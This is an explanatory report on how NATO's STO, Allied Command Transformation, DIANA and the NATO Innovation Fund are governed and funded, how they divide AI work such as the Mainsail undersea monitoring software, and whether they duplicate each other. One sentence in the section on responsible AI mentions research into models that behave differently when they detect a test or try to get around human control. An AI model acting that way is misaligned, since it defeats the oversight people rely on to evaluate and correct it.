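# NATO's Science and Technology Organization and its relations with DIANA, the NATO Innovation Fund and Allied Command Transformation

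## The four bodies: who controls them and who pays

NATO is a military alliance of 32 countries, the Allies, which all sit on its main political decision-making body, the North Atlantic Council. The Science and Technology Organization (STO) is NATO's body for collaborative defence research and scientific advice. Three other bodies work alongside it to bring new technology to the alliance. Allied Command Transformation (ACT) is a military command that defines what the forces will need and runs experiments. The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) selects, pays and coaches technology companies. The NATO Innovation Fund (NIF) is a venture capital fund that buys stakes in young companies in the hope that they grow.

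All four bodies deal with what NATO calls emerging and disruptive technologies, which cover nine priority areas: artificial intelligence, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic systems, space, new materials and manufacturing, energy and propulsion, and next-generation communications. Many are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Adoption means that armed forces buy a new technology and put it into regular use. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), the Allies' leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan at their 2025 summit in The Hague, which aims to get new products into the armed forces within 24 months.

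People still disagree about whether the four bodies duplicate each other's work and whether the newer ones are any faster. Both questions depend partly on who can give orders to whom and whose money each body spends.

### The Science and Technology Organization

The STO is a NATO organisation created by a 2012 reform that merged two older research bodies. Its charter, which the Council approved, gives its governance to the Science and Technology Board (STB), a committee of national representatives. CMRE's *Annual report 2025* describes the STO as working under the authority of the Council through the Military Committee and the Conference of National Armaments Directors (since renamed a Committee). The Allies' senior officers sit on the first, and the national officials responsible for defence equipment sit on the second.

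The NATO Chief Scientist chairs the STB, heads an office at NATO headquarters in Brussels and acts as the alliance's senior scientific adviser. Steen Søndergaard, who holds the post, stresses in his *Foreword* to the same annual report how closely the STO's laboratory works with NATO's commands. Bryan Wells was still Chief Scientist in March 2025, when he signed the STO's accounts. In an interview that November, NATO Defense College's *NATO's Chief Scientist* (2025), Søndergaard spoke of reaching his first hundred days in the role.

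The Chief Scientist's authority has limits. The STO has three executive bodies: the Office of the Chief Scientist in Brussels, the Collaboration Support Office in Neuilly-sur-Seine, on the edge of Paris, and the Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) in La Spezia, Italy. Each has its own head and its own budget or income, and none controls the others, according to the accounts in NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025). (IBAN is the International Board of Auditors for NATO, the alliance's external auditor, which gave those accounts a clean opinion.)

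Most of the STO's research happens outside these three places, in national laboratories, universities and companies. It is done under the Collaborative Programme of Work, a yearly set of joint research activities. The programme had nearly 400 activities in 2024, according to NATO STO's *CPoW 2024*. Scientific and technical committees, whose members come from national and NATO bodies, direct and carry out the work, according to NATO's *Science and Technology Organization* (2023). There were eight committees in November 2025. The newest, on Technology and Science Incubation, was due to begin work that year, according to NATO STO. The Paris office gives the programme executive and administrative support.

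Each country pays its own scientists in the STO's research network. The STO could not pay them from its current personnel budget. In 2024 the whole organisation, including its laboratory, spent 23.0 million euros on personnel. The Chief Scientist puts the network at more than 5,000 scientists, and NATO's web page gives a figure of more than 6,000. Divided among 5,000 scientists, the 2024 spending would come to about 4,600 euros each. NATO provides the meeting place, the administration and the agreed programme, while each Ally decides which activities are worth its people's time.

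CMRE, by contrast, is a laboratory with its own staff, and customers pay it to do research. It began in 1959 as an anti-submarine research centre and still specialises in maritime work, including underwater acoustics, autonomous vehicles and the protection of seabed cables and pipelines. It has NATO's only two dedicated research ships, the *Alliance* and the *Leonardo*, which the Italian Navy crews. In 2024 it hired 24 staff and hosted 62 visiting scientists.

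Customer funding means that CMRE has to find buyers for its work. NATO bodies are supposed to break even and the STO may not borrow, so CMRE protects itself by asking customers to pay in advance or at agreed milestones. ACT is an important customer. CMRE carries out research under an ACT programme for maritime science and demonstrates the results to military operators, who can comment on the technology. At the end of 2024, other NATO bodies owed the STO 2.6 million euros, mainly for invoices to ACT. The STO had earned but not yet collected a further 4.7 million euros, mostly from services related to ACT.

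The Brussels and Paris offices do not need customers because they are common-funded, meaning that all Allies pay into a shared NATO budget by an agreed formula. Oversight also depends on the type of funding. For the common-funded offices, national representatives screen the yearly budget proposals and NATO's Budget Committee reviews spending twice a year. CMRE's financial plan, including the rates it charges, goes to a finance sub-group of the STB.

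In 2024 the STO's total expenses were 45.2 million euros, up from 38.5 million in 2023. Its revenue was 48.9 million, of which CMRE brought in over 36 million, or roughly three-quarters. That left about 12 or 13 million euros for the two offices that look after several hundred research activities. These figures understate what the STO costs the Allies because they leave out the scientists' salaries and the military staff whom Allies lend to the STO, including the ships' Italian crews. The host countries also generally charge little or nothing for the buildings.

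### Allied Command Transformation

ACT is one of the two strategic commands in NATO's military chain of command. It prepares the alliance's forces for the future, while the other, Allied Command Operations, plans and conducts operations. ACT has its headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, and replaced NATO's Atlantic command in 2003.

Allied Command Transformation is led by a single officer, the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation, and has no board of national representatives like those of the STO and DIANA. The commander answers to the Military Committee, which answers to the Council. Admiral Pierre Vandier of France held the post in September 2025. NATO's common-funded military budget pays for the command.

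NATO describes ACT's job as leading the alliance's military adaptation and coordinating national efforts so that NATO has the right capabilities. ACT therefore both gives the scientists requirements and buys their work. In October 2024, for example, CMRE led major experiments at ACT's Innovation Continuum event, where it demonstrated autonomous systems and a tool for monitoring undersea infrastructure. The ties between command and laboratory are old. The 1959 research centre belonged to the Atlantic command, and the commander of ACT kept formal custody of the two research ships until the Council transferred it to CMRE at the start of 2016.

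### DIANA

Allied leaders agreed to launch DIANA at their Brussels summit in June 2021. Foreign ministers endorsed its charter in April 2022, and its board first met that October. DIANA's *Innovation for the Alliance* gives the founding year as 2023, probably because the accelerator opened its London office and launched its first programmes then. The better date is 2022, because ministers endorsed the charter that year. NATO's *Managing Director DIANA*, the 2026 advertisement for the accelerator's top job, also gives 2022.

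DIANA is legally a subsidiary body of NATO and as official a part of the alliance as the STO, but it has a different place in the hierarchy. Its Board of Directors has one representative from each member country, and NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025) describes DIANA as reporting to the Council under its own charter. It does not report through the Military Committee or the armaments directors. The vacancy notice lists the committee of armaments directors, to which the STO answers, as a stakeholder with whom DIANA's managing director must maintain good relations. It also lists the two strategic commands and the STO.

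DIANA's board approves strategic guidance every two years, and the staff design competitions around it. In each competition, DIANA sets out a defence or security problem and invites companies to propose dual-use technologies that might help solve it. It gives the winners grants without taking shares in return, along with coaching and access to test centres. About 90 civilian and military staff run the competitions and support from London, Halifax in Canada and Tallinn in Estonia. DIANA also relies on an affiliated network of 16 accelerator sites and over 200 test centres, most of them in existing universities and research centres. The most recent intake given in the vacancy notice was 150 companies and other innovators.

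DIANA is funded through what NATO calls joint funding. The countries taking part in a body share its costs under their own arrangement, separate from the common budget, and NATO keeps political and financial oversight. All 32 Allies support DIANA. Its managing director drafts a yearly budget, a finance committee reviews it, and the board gives final approval.

The Secretary General, NATO's top civilian official, appoints DIANA's managing director, who is accountable to the board. Applications for the post were open until 17 August 2026, and NATO expected to hold the selection in October. The first challenge listed for the new director in the vacancy notice is getting armed forces to adopt companies' products. An audit has since added evidence on DIANA's performance, which is best discussed with the question of speed.

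### The NATO Innovation Fund

DIANA describes the NIF as a privately owned, for-profit entity with permission to use the NATO name. The Fund is not a NATO body, and NATO as an organisation has no money in it and no part in its decisions. The capital comes from individual Allied governments, which are limited partners, meaning that they put money into the Fund and leave the choice of investments to its managers. The Fund does not have to finance any of the companies DIANA selects.

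The NATO Innovation Fund is easily mistaken for part of NATO. NATO's web page on innovation lists it among the relevant bodies "within NATO", although the heading adds the word "affiliated". When the Fund set up an advisory council, the members included NATO's Deputy Secretary General and the commander of ACT (NATO Innovation Fund, 2025). The Fund's leaders also took part in a meeting of the North Atlantic Council on 4 November 2026 (NATO, 2026). These links give NATO influence over the Fund, possibly a good deal of it, but they do not put the Fund under the Council's authority in the way that the STO and DIANA are.

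NATO and DIANA differ slightly on how the Fund treats DIANA's companies. NATO stated in June 2025 that the Fund would give priority to companies that had come through DIANA and had their headquarters in a participating country. DIANA says the Fund has no legal obligation to invest in its companies but can do so if they fit the Fund's investment targets. The two statements are compatible if the priority is a preference and not an entitlement. Before Canada joined the Fund, The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that the Fund invests only in companies from participating countries. Under that rule, an American start-up could win a DIANA grant and still be ineligible for the Fund's investment.

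The Fund answers to its investors and to a board of directors, which Fiona Murray has chaired since September 2025. Ari Kristinn Jónsson, a former NASA researcher and university president, became its president on 1 April 2026 and oversees daily operations from Amsterdam. The investing countries' representatives have varied backgrounds, and those the NATO Innovation Fund (2026) quoted on Jónsson's appointment included an Italian navy captain and an investment director at the Finnish investment company Tesi.

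Membership has always been voluntary and has grown slowly. Seventeen Allies signed up to develop the framework in October 2021, and the leaders of 22 committed at the Madrid summit in June 2022. Finland and Sweden followed when they joined NATO, bringing the total to 24 by March 2024.

Canada had said since 2023 that it intended to join the NATO Innovation Fund, and in April 2024 its government announced that it had set money aside, but a year later it was still not an investor. In July 2026 the Prime Minister announced negotiations to enter the Fund's first sub-fund. Canada formally became the 25th Ally in the Fund, and the first from North America, on 21 November 2026, according to the Department of National Defence's *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026). *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m* (Dina, 2026) gives the commitment as 64.59 million euros,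 about 100 million Canadian dollars. The state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada will hold and manage the stake.

Canada's entry into the NATO Innovation Fund takes total commitments past 1.1 billion euros. Seven Allies remain outside the Fund: Albania, Croatia, France, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Slovenia and the United States. The absence of the United States and France affects the Fund's reach most, because both have large defence and technology industries. Each of the seven still has a seat on DIANA's board.

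The amounts in the table below measure different things. The STO figure is one year's spending, while the NIF figure is capital that governments have promised for a planned investment period of 15 years.

| | STO | ACT | DIANA | NIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2012 | 2003 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Legal status | NATO organisation with its own charter | NATO strategic command | NATO subsidiary body with its own charter | Private, for-profit fund outside NATO |
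| Governed by | STB, with national representatives | Its commander | Board with one member per Ally | Board of directors |
| Answers to | Council, through the Military Committee and the armaments directors | Military Committee, then the Council | Council | Its 25 investing Allies |
| Source of money | Common funding for two offices; customers for CMRE; Allies pay their own scientists | Common-funded military budget | Joint funding | Capital from investing Allies |
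| Scale | 45.2 million euros in expenses (2024) | One of two strategic commands | About 90 staff (2026) | Over 1.1 billion euros committed (November 2026) |
| Leader | Steen Søndergaard, Chief Scientist | Admiral Pierre Vandier (September 2025) | Managing director; post advertised until August 2026 | Ari Kristinn Jónsson, president |

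## Who does what on artificial intelligence

No single NATO body is in charge of artificial intelligence. The STO researches it, ACT tests it in exercises, DIANA pays companies to develop products that use it, and the NIF buys stakes in a few companies that build it. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCI Agency), which provides the alliance's digital services, also comes up often.

### The division of labour on paper

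The *NATO Science & Technology Strategy* (NATO, 2025), which the Allies' defence ministers endorsed on 5 June 2025, describes how NATO divides this work among bodies that already had their own tasks. Under the strategy, the STO is the focal point for coordinating all science and technology work in NATO and gives senior political and military leaders evidence-based advice. ACT defines the capabilities the forces need and encourages them to adopt new technology. Its commander also leads on science and technology among the strategic commands and must keep research priorities in line with military requirements.

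DIANA and the NIF are responsible for speeding up dual-use innovation. NATO groups the two as its "innovation community". The Strategy mistakenly calls the Fund the "NATO Investment Fund". A committee of the Allies' deputy ambassadors sets the overall innovation policy.

None of these roles is specific to AI, and a single AI project can fall under several of them. For example, an algorithm for spotting suspicious ships may start as STO research, meet a requirement from ACT and end up as software on networks that the NCI Agency runs under a separate digital committee. The STO has a coordinating role, but the Strategy gives it no authority to approve or stop a project at ACT or DIANA, so that role does not settle who is in charge.

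### Foresight and research

In May 2022 the STO and the NCI Agency began a joint study of AI and its military implications with a workshop in The Hague. According to the NCI Agency's *NATO launches artificial intelligence strategic initiative* (2022), more than 80 experts from defence research institutes, industry and universities took part. They used a von Kármán horizon scan, in which technologists and military leaders assess the state of a field, its outlook for the next ten years, its usefulness to armed forces, and possible investments in it. Earlier scans covered laser weapons, quantum technologies and 3D imaging.

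FedScoop, an American news site that covers government technology, reported that a group of experts would spend the rest of 2022 preparing recommendations on how NATO could develop and apply AI. Their scan appears in *NATO STO Highlights 2023*, the NATO Science & Technology Organization's review of that year's work. The experts started half a year before ChatGPT was released, so their ten-year outlook probably became outdated quickly.

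The NATO Science & Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* (2025) describes six trends, one of which is a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology. Respondents rated each trend's likely impact on NATO from 0 to 10 and estimated when it would reach full maturity. The report's main judgements on AI and quantum technology are that progress will still depend on large amounts of good data, that finding, training and keeping skilled people will be an important part of the competition, and that like-minded nations will have to pool expertise and resources to win.

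AI also features in several of the other trends. The STO's analysts write that people already use it to reduce public trust in governments, institutions and science. They expect public communication, regulation and education to do more against this in the short term than technical fixes. They also report that some experts doubt the usual crisis communication channels will be enough once AI is widespread in military systems. Another worry is that armed forces will increasingly depend on private companies for critical needs.

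These judgements are too broad to help a commander choose between two systems, and they do not represent NATO's official position. The report is still an example of cooperation, since ACT and the NCI Agency both supported the STO's analysis.

The STO's research groups deal with narrower problems. The STO's *2024 Highlights* describes one group that designed a system for planning which sensors to use on a mission when several countries pool them. The group built simulated scenarios with different sensors, vehicles and network connections, and used models to work out whether a proposed allocation would meet the mission's objectives. The group also produced material for a common NATO standard on planning with shared sensors. The simulations support the planning method but do not show how well it would work with real equipment and in bad weather.

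Participants in a specialists' meeting on machine learning and cognitive radar (radar that adapts its own operation to what it detects) exchanged current research and identified guidelines for designing next-generation radar systems and validating them by experiment. At a symposium on computing close to the front line, researchers proposed using AI to manage networks, predict when equipment will need maintenance, and support electronic warfare and decision-making. They also warned that the added complexity would require new approaches to cybersecurity.

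The STO took one AI prototype, ANTICIPE (Augmented Near real-time Instrument for Critical Information Processing and Evaluation), much closer to military use. The prototype helps a headquarters track the facts a commander needs before making a decision by automatically extracting and processing information from land, sea, air and other sources. ACT planned an experiment with the STO's research group around Steadfast Jupiter, a 2023 NATO exercise, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Human Considerations in Artificial Intelligence for Command and Control* (2023).

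According to the NATO Science & Technology Organization, ANTICIPE was the first AI decision-support tool tested in an exercise based on Article 5, NATO's collective defence clause. The researchers analysed how far operators trusted the tool, how well they understood the situation, how they worked with the software and how much mental effort it took. They concluded that such a tool can improve the handling of critical information and so speed up decisions. Their published summary has no figures for the time saved or the tool's errors, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

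### Products and capital

DIANA addresses similar military problems by funding companies. In July 2026 it selected ten for a challenge on helping NATO's forces make better decisions. They include Onebrief, Hadean and Picogrid, according to Halldale's *NATO Selects Ten Companies for Decision Challenge*. Each company receives 100,000 euros to develop AI, machine learning and other software for operational planning.

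The companies have to build on an existing product, Maven Smart System NATO, which the NCI Agency bought from the American company Palantir in 2025. It combines data from many sources to help staff follow events, choose targets and plan operations. The challenge is due to end by December 2026 with demonstrations that the relevant NATO commands will assess.

DIANA's military partner in this challenge is Allied Command Operations, not ACT. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the Maven task force at the operational headquarters, told Halldale that the challenge was the first to pair NATO's warfighters directly with DIANA and the technology companies. ACT is formally the command that promotes adoption, but here the future users work directly with the companies. That should help the companies learn what planners need, but it also ties their products closely to Maven, which may make them harder to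 sell to an Ally that uses a different system.

AI also features in DIANA's regular yearly programme. The ten challenges for 2026 included one on autonomy and uncrewed systems and one on data-assisted decision-making. Companies may also use AI in products for the other challenges, such as those on communications, logistics and space.

Allied Command Transformation (ACT) has its own AI projects, meant to help its staff soon. Its Adoption Board chooses Beacon Projects, one of which uses AI to help write scenarios for military exercises. Staff normally script by hand the long list of events and incidents that force participants to make decisions. ACT expects the tool to reduce that work and make exercises less predictable. The project is much less ambitious than using AI to advise a commander in war, and mistakes would be easier to catch before they did any harm.

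The NATO Innovation Fund invests in companies and does not commission AI for NATO. Its first direct investments, announced in June 2024, included Fractile, a British company that designs chips for running large AI models, and ARX Robotics, a German maker of uncrewed ground vehicles. Fractile's chips would be useful to almost any organisation that runs AI, civilian or military, while ARX sells to armed forces. The Fund's managers do not have to follow ACT's requirements or the STO's research priorities when they choose companies.

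### Mainsail: from research to daily use

CMRE's undersea monitoring software, Mainsail, is one of the best-documented cases of NATO research on AI reaching a military user. It is meant to protect seabed cables and pipelines from sabotage. In a video that NATO (2025) released in February, CMRE's director, Eric Pouliquen, said that recent attacks had all been different. He mentioned the damage to the Nord Stream gas pipelines, which he believed a detonation had caused, and a ship that had dragged its anchor through cables. Software that looks for only one type of attack would therefore miss others.

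Mainsail collects data from sources such as satellite images, sonar and underwater sensors, and displays ships on an interactive map alongside cables and pipelines. When a ship behaves unusually, the software alerts the operator in real time. The operator can then replay the ship's track and examine the incident.

Analysts use machine learning to study the normal movements of ships in an area, which NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Mainsail* (2025) calls patterns of life, so that unusual movements stand out. CMRE has also tested an AI algorithm that estimates how far away several ships are from the noise they make. It needs only one hydrophone, an underwater microphone that emits no signal. The sensor platform processes the data on board and sends the distance estimates to Mainsail's operators in real time.

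ACT paid for several years of research at CMRE on AI, machine learning and remote sensing, and the Mainsail software uses the results, according to CMRE's *Critical Undersea Infrastructure and Support to Operations*. ACT funds the software together with Allied Maritime Command (MARCOM), the part of Allied Command Operations that commands NATO's naval forces from Northwood, near London. MARCOM also pays for continuing support, which includes fixing bugs, improving the interface and preparing the prototype for production use.

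ACT's Innovation Branch brought staff from the naval command MARCOM's centre for the security of undersea infrastructure together with CMRE's software developers and data scientists before the product was finished. Lieutenant Commander Grant Bentley, a Royal Navy officer at the centre, told ACT that the results were remarkable after "just a few months of development". That speed depended on years of research that ACT had already funded, so getting from an idea to a usable tool took longer than a few months.

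ACT's exercises let the developers try the software with military users. At the October 2024 demonstration, naval staff saw how Mainsail might work with other systems. In September 2025 CMRE took the software to two exercises off Portugal, where it combined data from several sources and alerted operators to ships behaving oddly near the exercise's undersea infrastructure. CMRE's *Interoperability Technology Demonstrations* counts this as a success. But exercise organisers know where the infrastructure is and can arrange suspicious behaviour, which makes detection easier than in a busy sea where a saboteur is trying to look normal.

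Staff at the naval centre now use Mainsail every day, and Søndergaard confirms that MARCOM uses it. CMRE still calls it an operational prototype. There is much better evidence that Mainsail is used than that it is effective, because neither CMRE's account nor ACT's gives the number of false alarms or of real incidents that it helped to detect.

Task Force X is a related project that is easily confused with Mainsail. It uses uncrewed vehicles and other new technology alongside conventional forces to detect and deter hostile activity, whereas Mainsail analyses data. In 2025 the research ship *Alliance*, CMRE's uncrewed vehicles and Task Force X's uncrewed systems in the Baltic sent live data to an ACT-led exercise that tests whether different countries' digital systems can work together. The exercise also received position signals from commercial ships.

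This data went through a CMRE toolkit for controlling uncrewed vehicles under a common NATO standard. At the Portuguese exercises that followed, CMRE connected more than 200 vehicles and sensors, which exchanged several thousand messages a minute. Task Force X therefore helped test how NATO systems share data. CMRE does not describe a direct feed from the task force into Mainsail, so the task force should not get credit for Mainsail's alerts.

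### Links between the bodies

The best-documented link is ACT's funding for research at CMRE. Besides Mainsail, ACT funds a project that uses AI and machine learning to make the large datasets from CMRE's experiments easier to find and reuse. In 2025 CMRE opened the resulting data catalogue to users elsewhere in NATO and in the member countries, according to CMRE's *Maritime Resource Enablers*. ACT also paid for CMRE to show an aerial drone at a demonstration in Istanbul that October, where it found, tracked and reported drifting naval mines without an operator's help.

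ACT and CMRE also built a data-sharing platform. The owner of a dataset publishes a description of it with a security classification, other users search the descriptions and request access, and the platform applies the access rules. At the exercises off Portugal, it gave more than 150 users controlled access to hundreds of data products. The platform addresses the problem of getting enough good data, which the STO's trends report puts at the centre of AI development, though it is not itself an AI system.

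Operational headquarters have begun to pay for their own versions of this work. Allied Command Operations' headquarters commissioned a pilot data catalogue from CMRE, based on one CMRE had already developed. MARCOM supports Mainsail under a similar arrangement, in which ACT pays for the early research and the headquarters that wants the result pays to adapt it. Pouliquen wrote in the NATO Science & Technology Organization's 2024 review that the two headquarters and ACT were sending CMRE more requests for work.

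ACT's cooperation with the STO's wider research network has also produced the ANTICIPE experiment and the trends report. DIANA is working with Allied Command Operations, but this cooperation will remain unproven until the commands have assessed the ten companies' demonstrations.

Much of what NATO has published about the STO's relations with DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund describes intentions. One goal of the 2025 Strategy is to make faster and better use of research results, including in innovation initiatives. Neither that goal nor the DIANA director's duty to maintain good relations with the STO is evidence that an STO algorithm has reached a DIANA company, or that an STO scientist's advice has changed one of the Fund's investments.

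### Responsible use and the reliability of AI

The rules for responsible use of AI come from outside the four bodies. Allied defence ministers adopted six principles in NATO's first AI strategy in 2021. Military AI must be lawful, reliable and governable. It must also be explainable and traceable, have people who are responsible and accountable for it, and have safeguards against unwanted bias. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. In 2022 the ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, made up of Allied representatives, to turn these principles into practical standards. Its first task was to develop a certification standard for responsible AI.

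The STO contributes research, especially on the people who use AI, such as the operators in the ANTICIPE experiment. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper in the STO's meeting proceedings, draws on four years of work by an STO research group. It covers a system's whole life, which starts well before operators use it. It lists performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments among its reasons for involving people. How people are involved depends on the type of system and its use. Many military applications divide tasks between people and software, and the division has to serve those same aims.

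This research is relevant to safety because an operator who trusts a tool too much may accept a bad recommendation, and one who trusts it too little may ignore a good one. AI companies and government institutes also study the models themselves, for example whether a model behaves differently when it detects a possible test, or whether it tries to get around human control. None of the STO studies above examines those questions, and DIANA's decision challenge is a competition to develop products. If a company built its product on a commercial language model, NATO would depend partly on the safety work of the model's developer.

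NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide network, including DIANA's affiliated test centres, to test, evaluate, verify and validate AI systems. The STO's work on human control could help those centres decide what to test, but under the strategy each Ally remains responsible for the AI that its own forces use.

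## Do the bodies duplicate each other's work?

The STO, ACT and DIANA all work on AI, quantum technology and undersea surveillance, and the NIF invests in companies working on the same list of priority technologies. NATO says the bodies do different jobs and need closer coordination. Its critics say the bodies' interests overlap and no one is in charge of the whole. Both sides argue mostly from mandates and lists of topics, because there is little evidence on individual projects.

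### The case for separate bodies

In its Science & Technology Strategy, NATO (2025) attributes the complexity of the arrangement to the different missions in the bodies' charters. A scientist who measures how sound travels under water, an officer who writes military requirements and an adviser who coaches a start-up have little daily work in common, even if all three deal with submarines. Merging the bodies would not remove any of these jobs. NATO would rather keep the bodies separate, have them share information earlier and put researchers in direct contact with the armed forces.

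DIANA's mission includes some protection against duplication. DIANA has to build on what NATO's member countries and other bodies already have, according to NATO's *Note succincte du Collège international des auditeurs externes de l’OTAN* (2025), the external auditors' summary of DIANA's accounts. Its network of test centres does this by using existing centres.

David van Weel gave a different reason for keeping the newer bodies separate. He was NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber when the Allies set up DIANA and the Fund. Hawser (2024), in *How can NATO regain its technological and innovative edge?*, quotes him as wanting the two bodies "at a reasonable distance from NATO headquarters" and from its procedures and politics. He still wanted them linked to the armed forces, so that someone would use the technology.

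NATO's Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, made up of 12 experts from companies and universities, had made a similar case. The group wrote in its annual report (NATO, 2021) that the alliance had no effective way of working with small companies and academics on disruptive technology. It said DIANA would therefore have to be "markedly different from other entities within NATO", with the freedom to take risks and adapt its own procedures. It also warned that DIANA would become redundant if it merely repeated existing initiatives. Deeph Chana, who chaired the group, later became DIANA's managing director.

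These arguments explain well why DIANA is not a department at headquarters, but they are weaker reasons for separating it from CMRE, which is also far from Brussels and already depends on paying customers.

### The critics

The most direct criticism came from an October 2023 conference at Wilton Park, a British centre for policy discussions. The chairs of its technology working group were Camille Grand, a former NATO Assistant Secretary General for Defence Investment, and Gordon Davis, a retired American general who had been a deputy in the same division. In Wilton Park's *Appendix 1* (2023), the group says that the STO, the strategic commands, DIANA, the Fund and several others have "different agendas and priorities". It concludes that the way NATO organises innovation is "not fit for purpose" and that companies struggle to work out whom to approach.

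The group complained about the lack of common direction, but it did not identify any two projects that did the same work, and it did not propose a merger. It wanted NATO to fund DIANA and the NIF fully and to adopt an overall technology strategy. It also suggested a frank external audit and, more tentatively, a chief technology officer for the whole of NATO.

NATO has since dealt with part of the complaint. *Innovation and technology* (2026) describes a "Front Door for Industry", a web portal where companies can find contracts, funding and test events in one place. The portal should help companies find the right body, but it does not determine which body should run a project.

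NATO also accepts some of the critics' description. In the 2025 Strategy, it acknowledges that each part of its science and technology system "has been established independently". It adds that putting technologies into use quickly requires money and synchronization "at a level that does not exist in NATO at this time". Here NATO admits that coordination is weak, but not that two bodies are doing the same research.

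Few outside studies look closely at the STO. *NATO Defense Innovation and Deep Tech* (Jorge Ricart, 2023), a study for the think tank Carnegie Europe, mentions it only in passing. It discusses duplication between NATO and its members, noting that Canada (which has since joined), France and the United States stayed out of the Fund mainly to avoid repeating their national programmes. The claim that the STO and DIANA repeat each other's work therefore rests largely on the topics they share.

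### From unified governance to coordination

NATO had already tried to bring its scattered research together ten years before it set up DIANA, through the 2012 reform that created the STO. Albert Husniaux, a Belgian major general, became the first Chief Scientist under that reform. In *NATO's Science and Technology Organisation*, Husniaux (2012) gave an American naval conference four reasons for the reform: austerity, the need for research to have more impact, unified governance of NATO science, and more visible and accountable leadership.

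Despite the phrase "unified governance", the reform merged only the Research and Technology Organisation and the undersea research centre in La Spezia. ACT, the NCI Agency and the Science for Peace and Security research grant programme stayed outside the new organisation. Husniaux's chart of how technology matures, from basic research to equipment in service, shows all three as separate contributors. The STB was to lead in setting priorities for NATO science as a whole, with ACT supplying many of the military requirements.

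In the strategy that the Council approved in July 2018, NATO (2018) stated that the charter gave the STB two tasks: to govern the STO directly and to provide "unified governance for NATO S&T" (science and technology). The Board had limited powers for the second task. It could write the strategy, choose priorities and act as the focal point for coordination. Once a year it would invite the other bodies to present their programmes before reporting to the Council on progress. The strategy "invited" those bodies to reflect it in their plans, but gave the Board no power to cancel a project run by ACT or the NCI Agency.

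Four years later the Allies founded DIANA and the Fund, and put neither under the STB. The 2025 Strategy still uses the term "focal point", but for the STO as a whole, and it leaves out the Board, unified governance and the annual review. It also divides the system into eight communities, compared with four in the 2018 text, and one of the eight is centred on DIANA and the Fund.

The wording used to describe the STO's coordinating role has changed more than the STO's authority. NATO still traces that role to the STO's charter, which suggests that the legal mandate is the same, and the Board already relied on persuasion to influence other bodies in 2018. The larger change is that more work now happens outside the Board's direct control. DIANA's expenses rose from 9.4 million euros in 2023 to 24.5 million in 2024, more than half of what the STO spent that year.

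### Shared topics and repeated work: undersea sensing

Undersea sensing is a good test of whether bodies that share a topic duplicate each other's work, because DIANA made it one of the three subjects of its first challenges in 2023 and CMRE has worked on it for over 60 years.

In its 2023 call for proposals, *Sensing and Surveillance*, DIANA sought better undersea communications and sensors that could watch a harbour-sized area more or less continuously, establish what normal conditions look like, track changes and detect unusual behaviour. Much of this was familiar to CMRE. Husniaux's 2012 list of the laboratory's core skills included underwater acoustics, signal processing, portable sensors and underwater communications. CMRE's Mainsail software also looks for unusual behaviour, though among ships.

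The timing makes the overlap look worse, because three NATO bodies were working on ways to monitor the sea within about two months of each other. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Request for Innovative Participation* (2023) invited companies and academics to enter a competition by 14 May with solutions for "Monitoring the Arctic: from space to seabed". In June 2023, DIANA launched its challenges and CMRE placed a cluster of sensor nodes on the seabed north of Tromsø in Norway.

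But CMRE and DIANA were doing different things. The Norwegian trial was part of CMRE's research on using uncrewed systems to find submarines (CMRE, 2023). Three of the nodes carried sonar sensors and magnetometers. The scientists studied how consistent the signals remained between places and over time as distances and Arctic conditions varied. The trial produced knowledge about how such sensors perform rather than a product for sale.

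DIANA paid companies to develop products. *NATO picks first flock of startup pitches in push for fresh tech* (Sprenger, 2023) reports that DIANA chose 44 companies from 1,300 proposals across its three subjects. Each received 100,000 euros for six months and could get another 300,000 for a second six months. One was Aquark, a British company working on miniature quantum technology. Another project, by the companies dotOcean and Marlinks, combines radar, cameras and infrared sensors on offshore structures with optical fibres that pick up sound under water. CMRE's measurements might help such companies but would not replace their products.

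ACT's competition was closer to DIANA's. Both bodies asked outsiders for ideas on monitoring the sea, and the same company could reasonably have applied to both. ACT was interested in the Arctic and DIANA in harbours, but the case for possible duplication is still stronger between these two competitions than between DIANA and the laboratory.

CMRE also helps test what companies make. On 14 November 2024, CMRE and NATO's special forces command organised an exercise in La Spezia in which divers and drones tried to get past underwater sensors, according to Military Times' *NATO drill sends divers, drones to sneak by underwater alarm sensors* (2024). Several companies supplied the sensors. This division of labour is sensible because a start-up cannot easily hire military divers. SWZ Maritime's *NATO tests underwater sensors to protect CUI* (2025) reports that CMRE's scientists also showed their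 own AI detection systems at the event, so the laboratory is a potential competitor to the companies it hosts.

The laboratory also deals directly with industry. In its *Notification of Intention (NOI) to Issue a Request for Information (RFI)* (2025), CMRE announced plans to consult companies about future test beds for underwater sensors and vehicles. DIANA says it consulted NATO stakeholders and end users widely before setting its latest naval challenge, described in *Challenging tradition with novel technologies in Maritime Operations* (2026). Such consultation can prevent repeated work if it includes people who know what CMRE has already tried.

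Any waste from duplication in 2023 was small, because the initial grants to all 44 companies came to 4.4 million euros and undersea sensing was only one of the three subjects. Some overlap at this stage may be useful, because nobody knows in advance which sensor will work best.

Foresight, the study of which technologies will matter in future, is a stronger example of overlap. The 2018 strategy mentioned both the STO's horizon scanning and ACT's foresight analysis. The Advisory Group then recommended horizon scanning for DIANA as well. NATO's Digital Policy Committee now oversees another foresight framework, for information and communications technology, with its own AI-assisted software. The bodies do cooperate, as ACT did on the STO's trends report, and the digital framework has a narrower subject. But all of them look for early signs of important technologies, and NATO could probably do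 some of this work once and share it.

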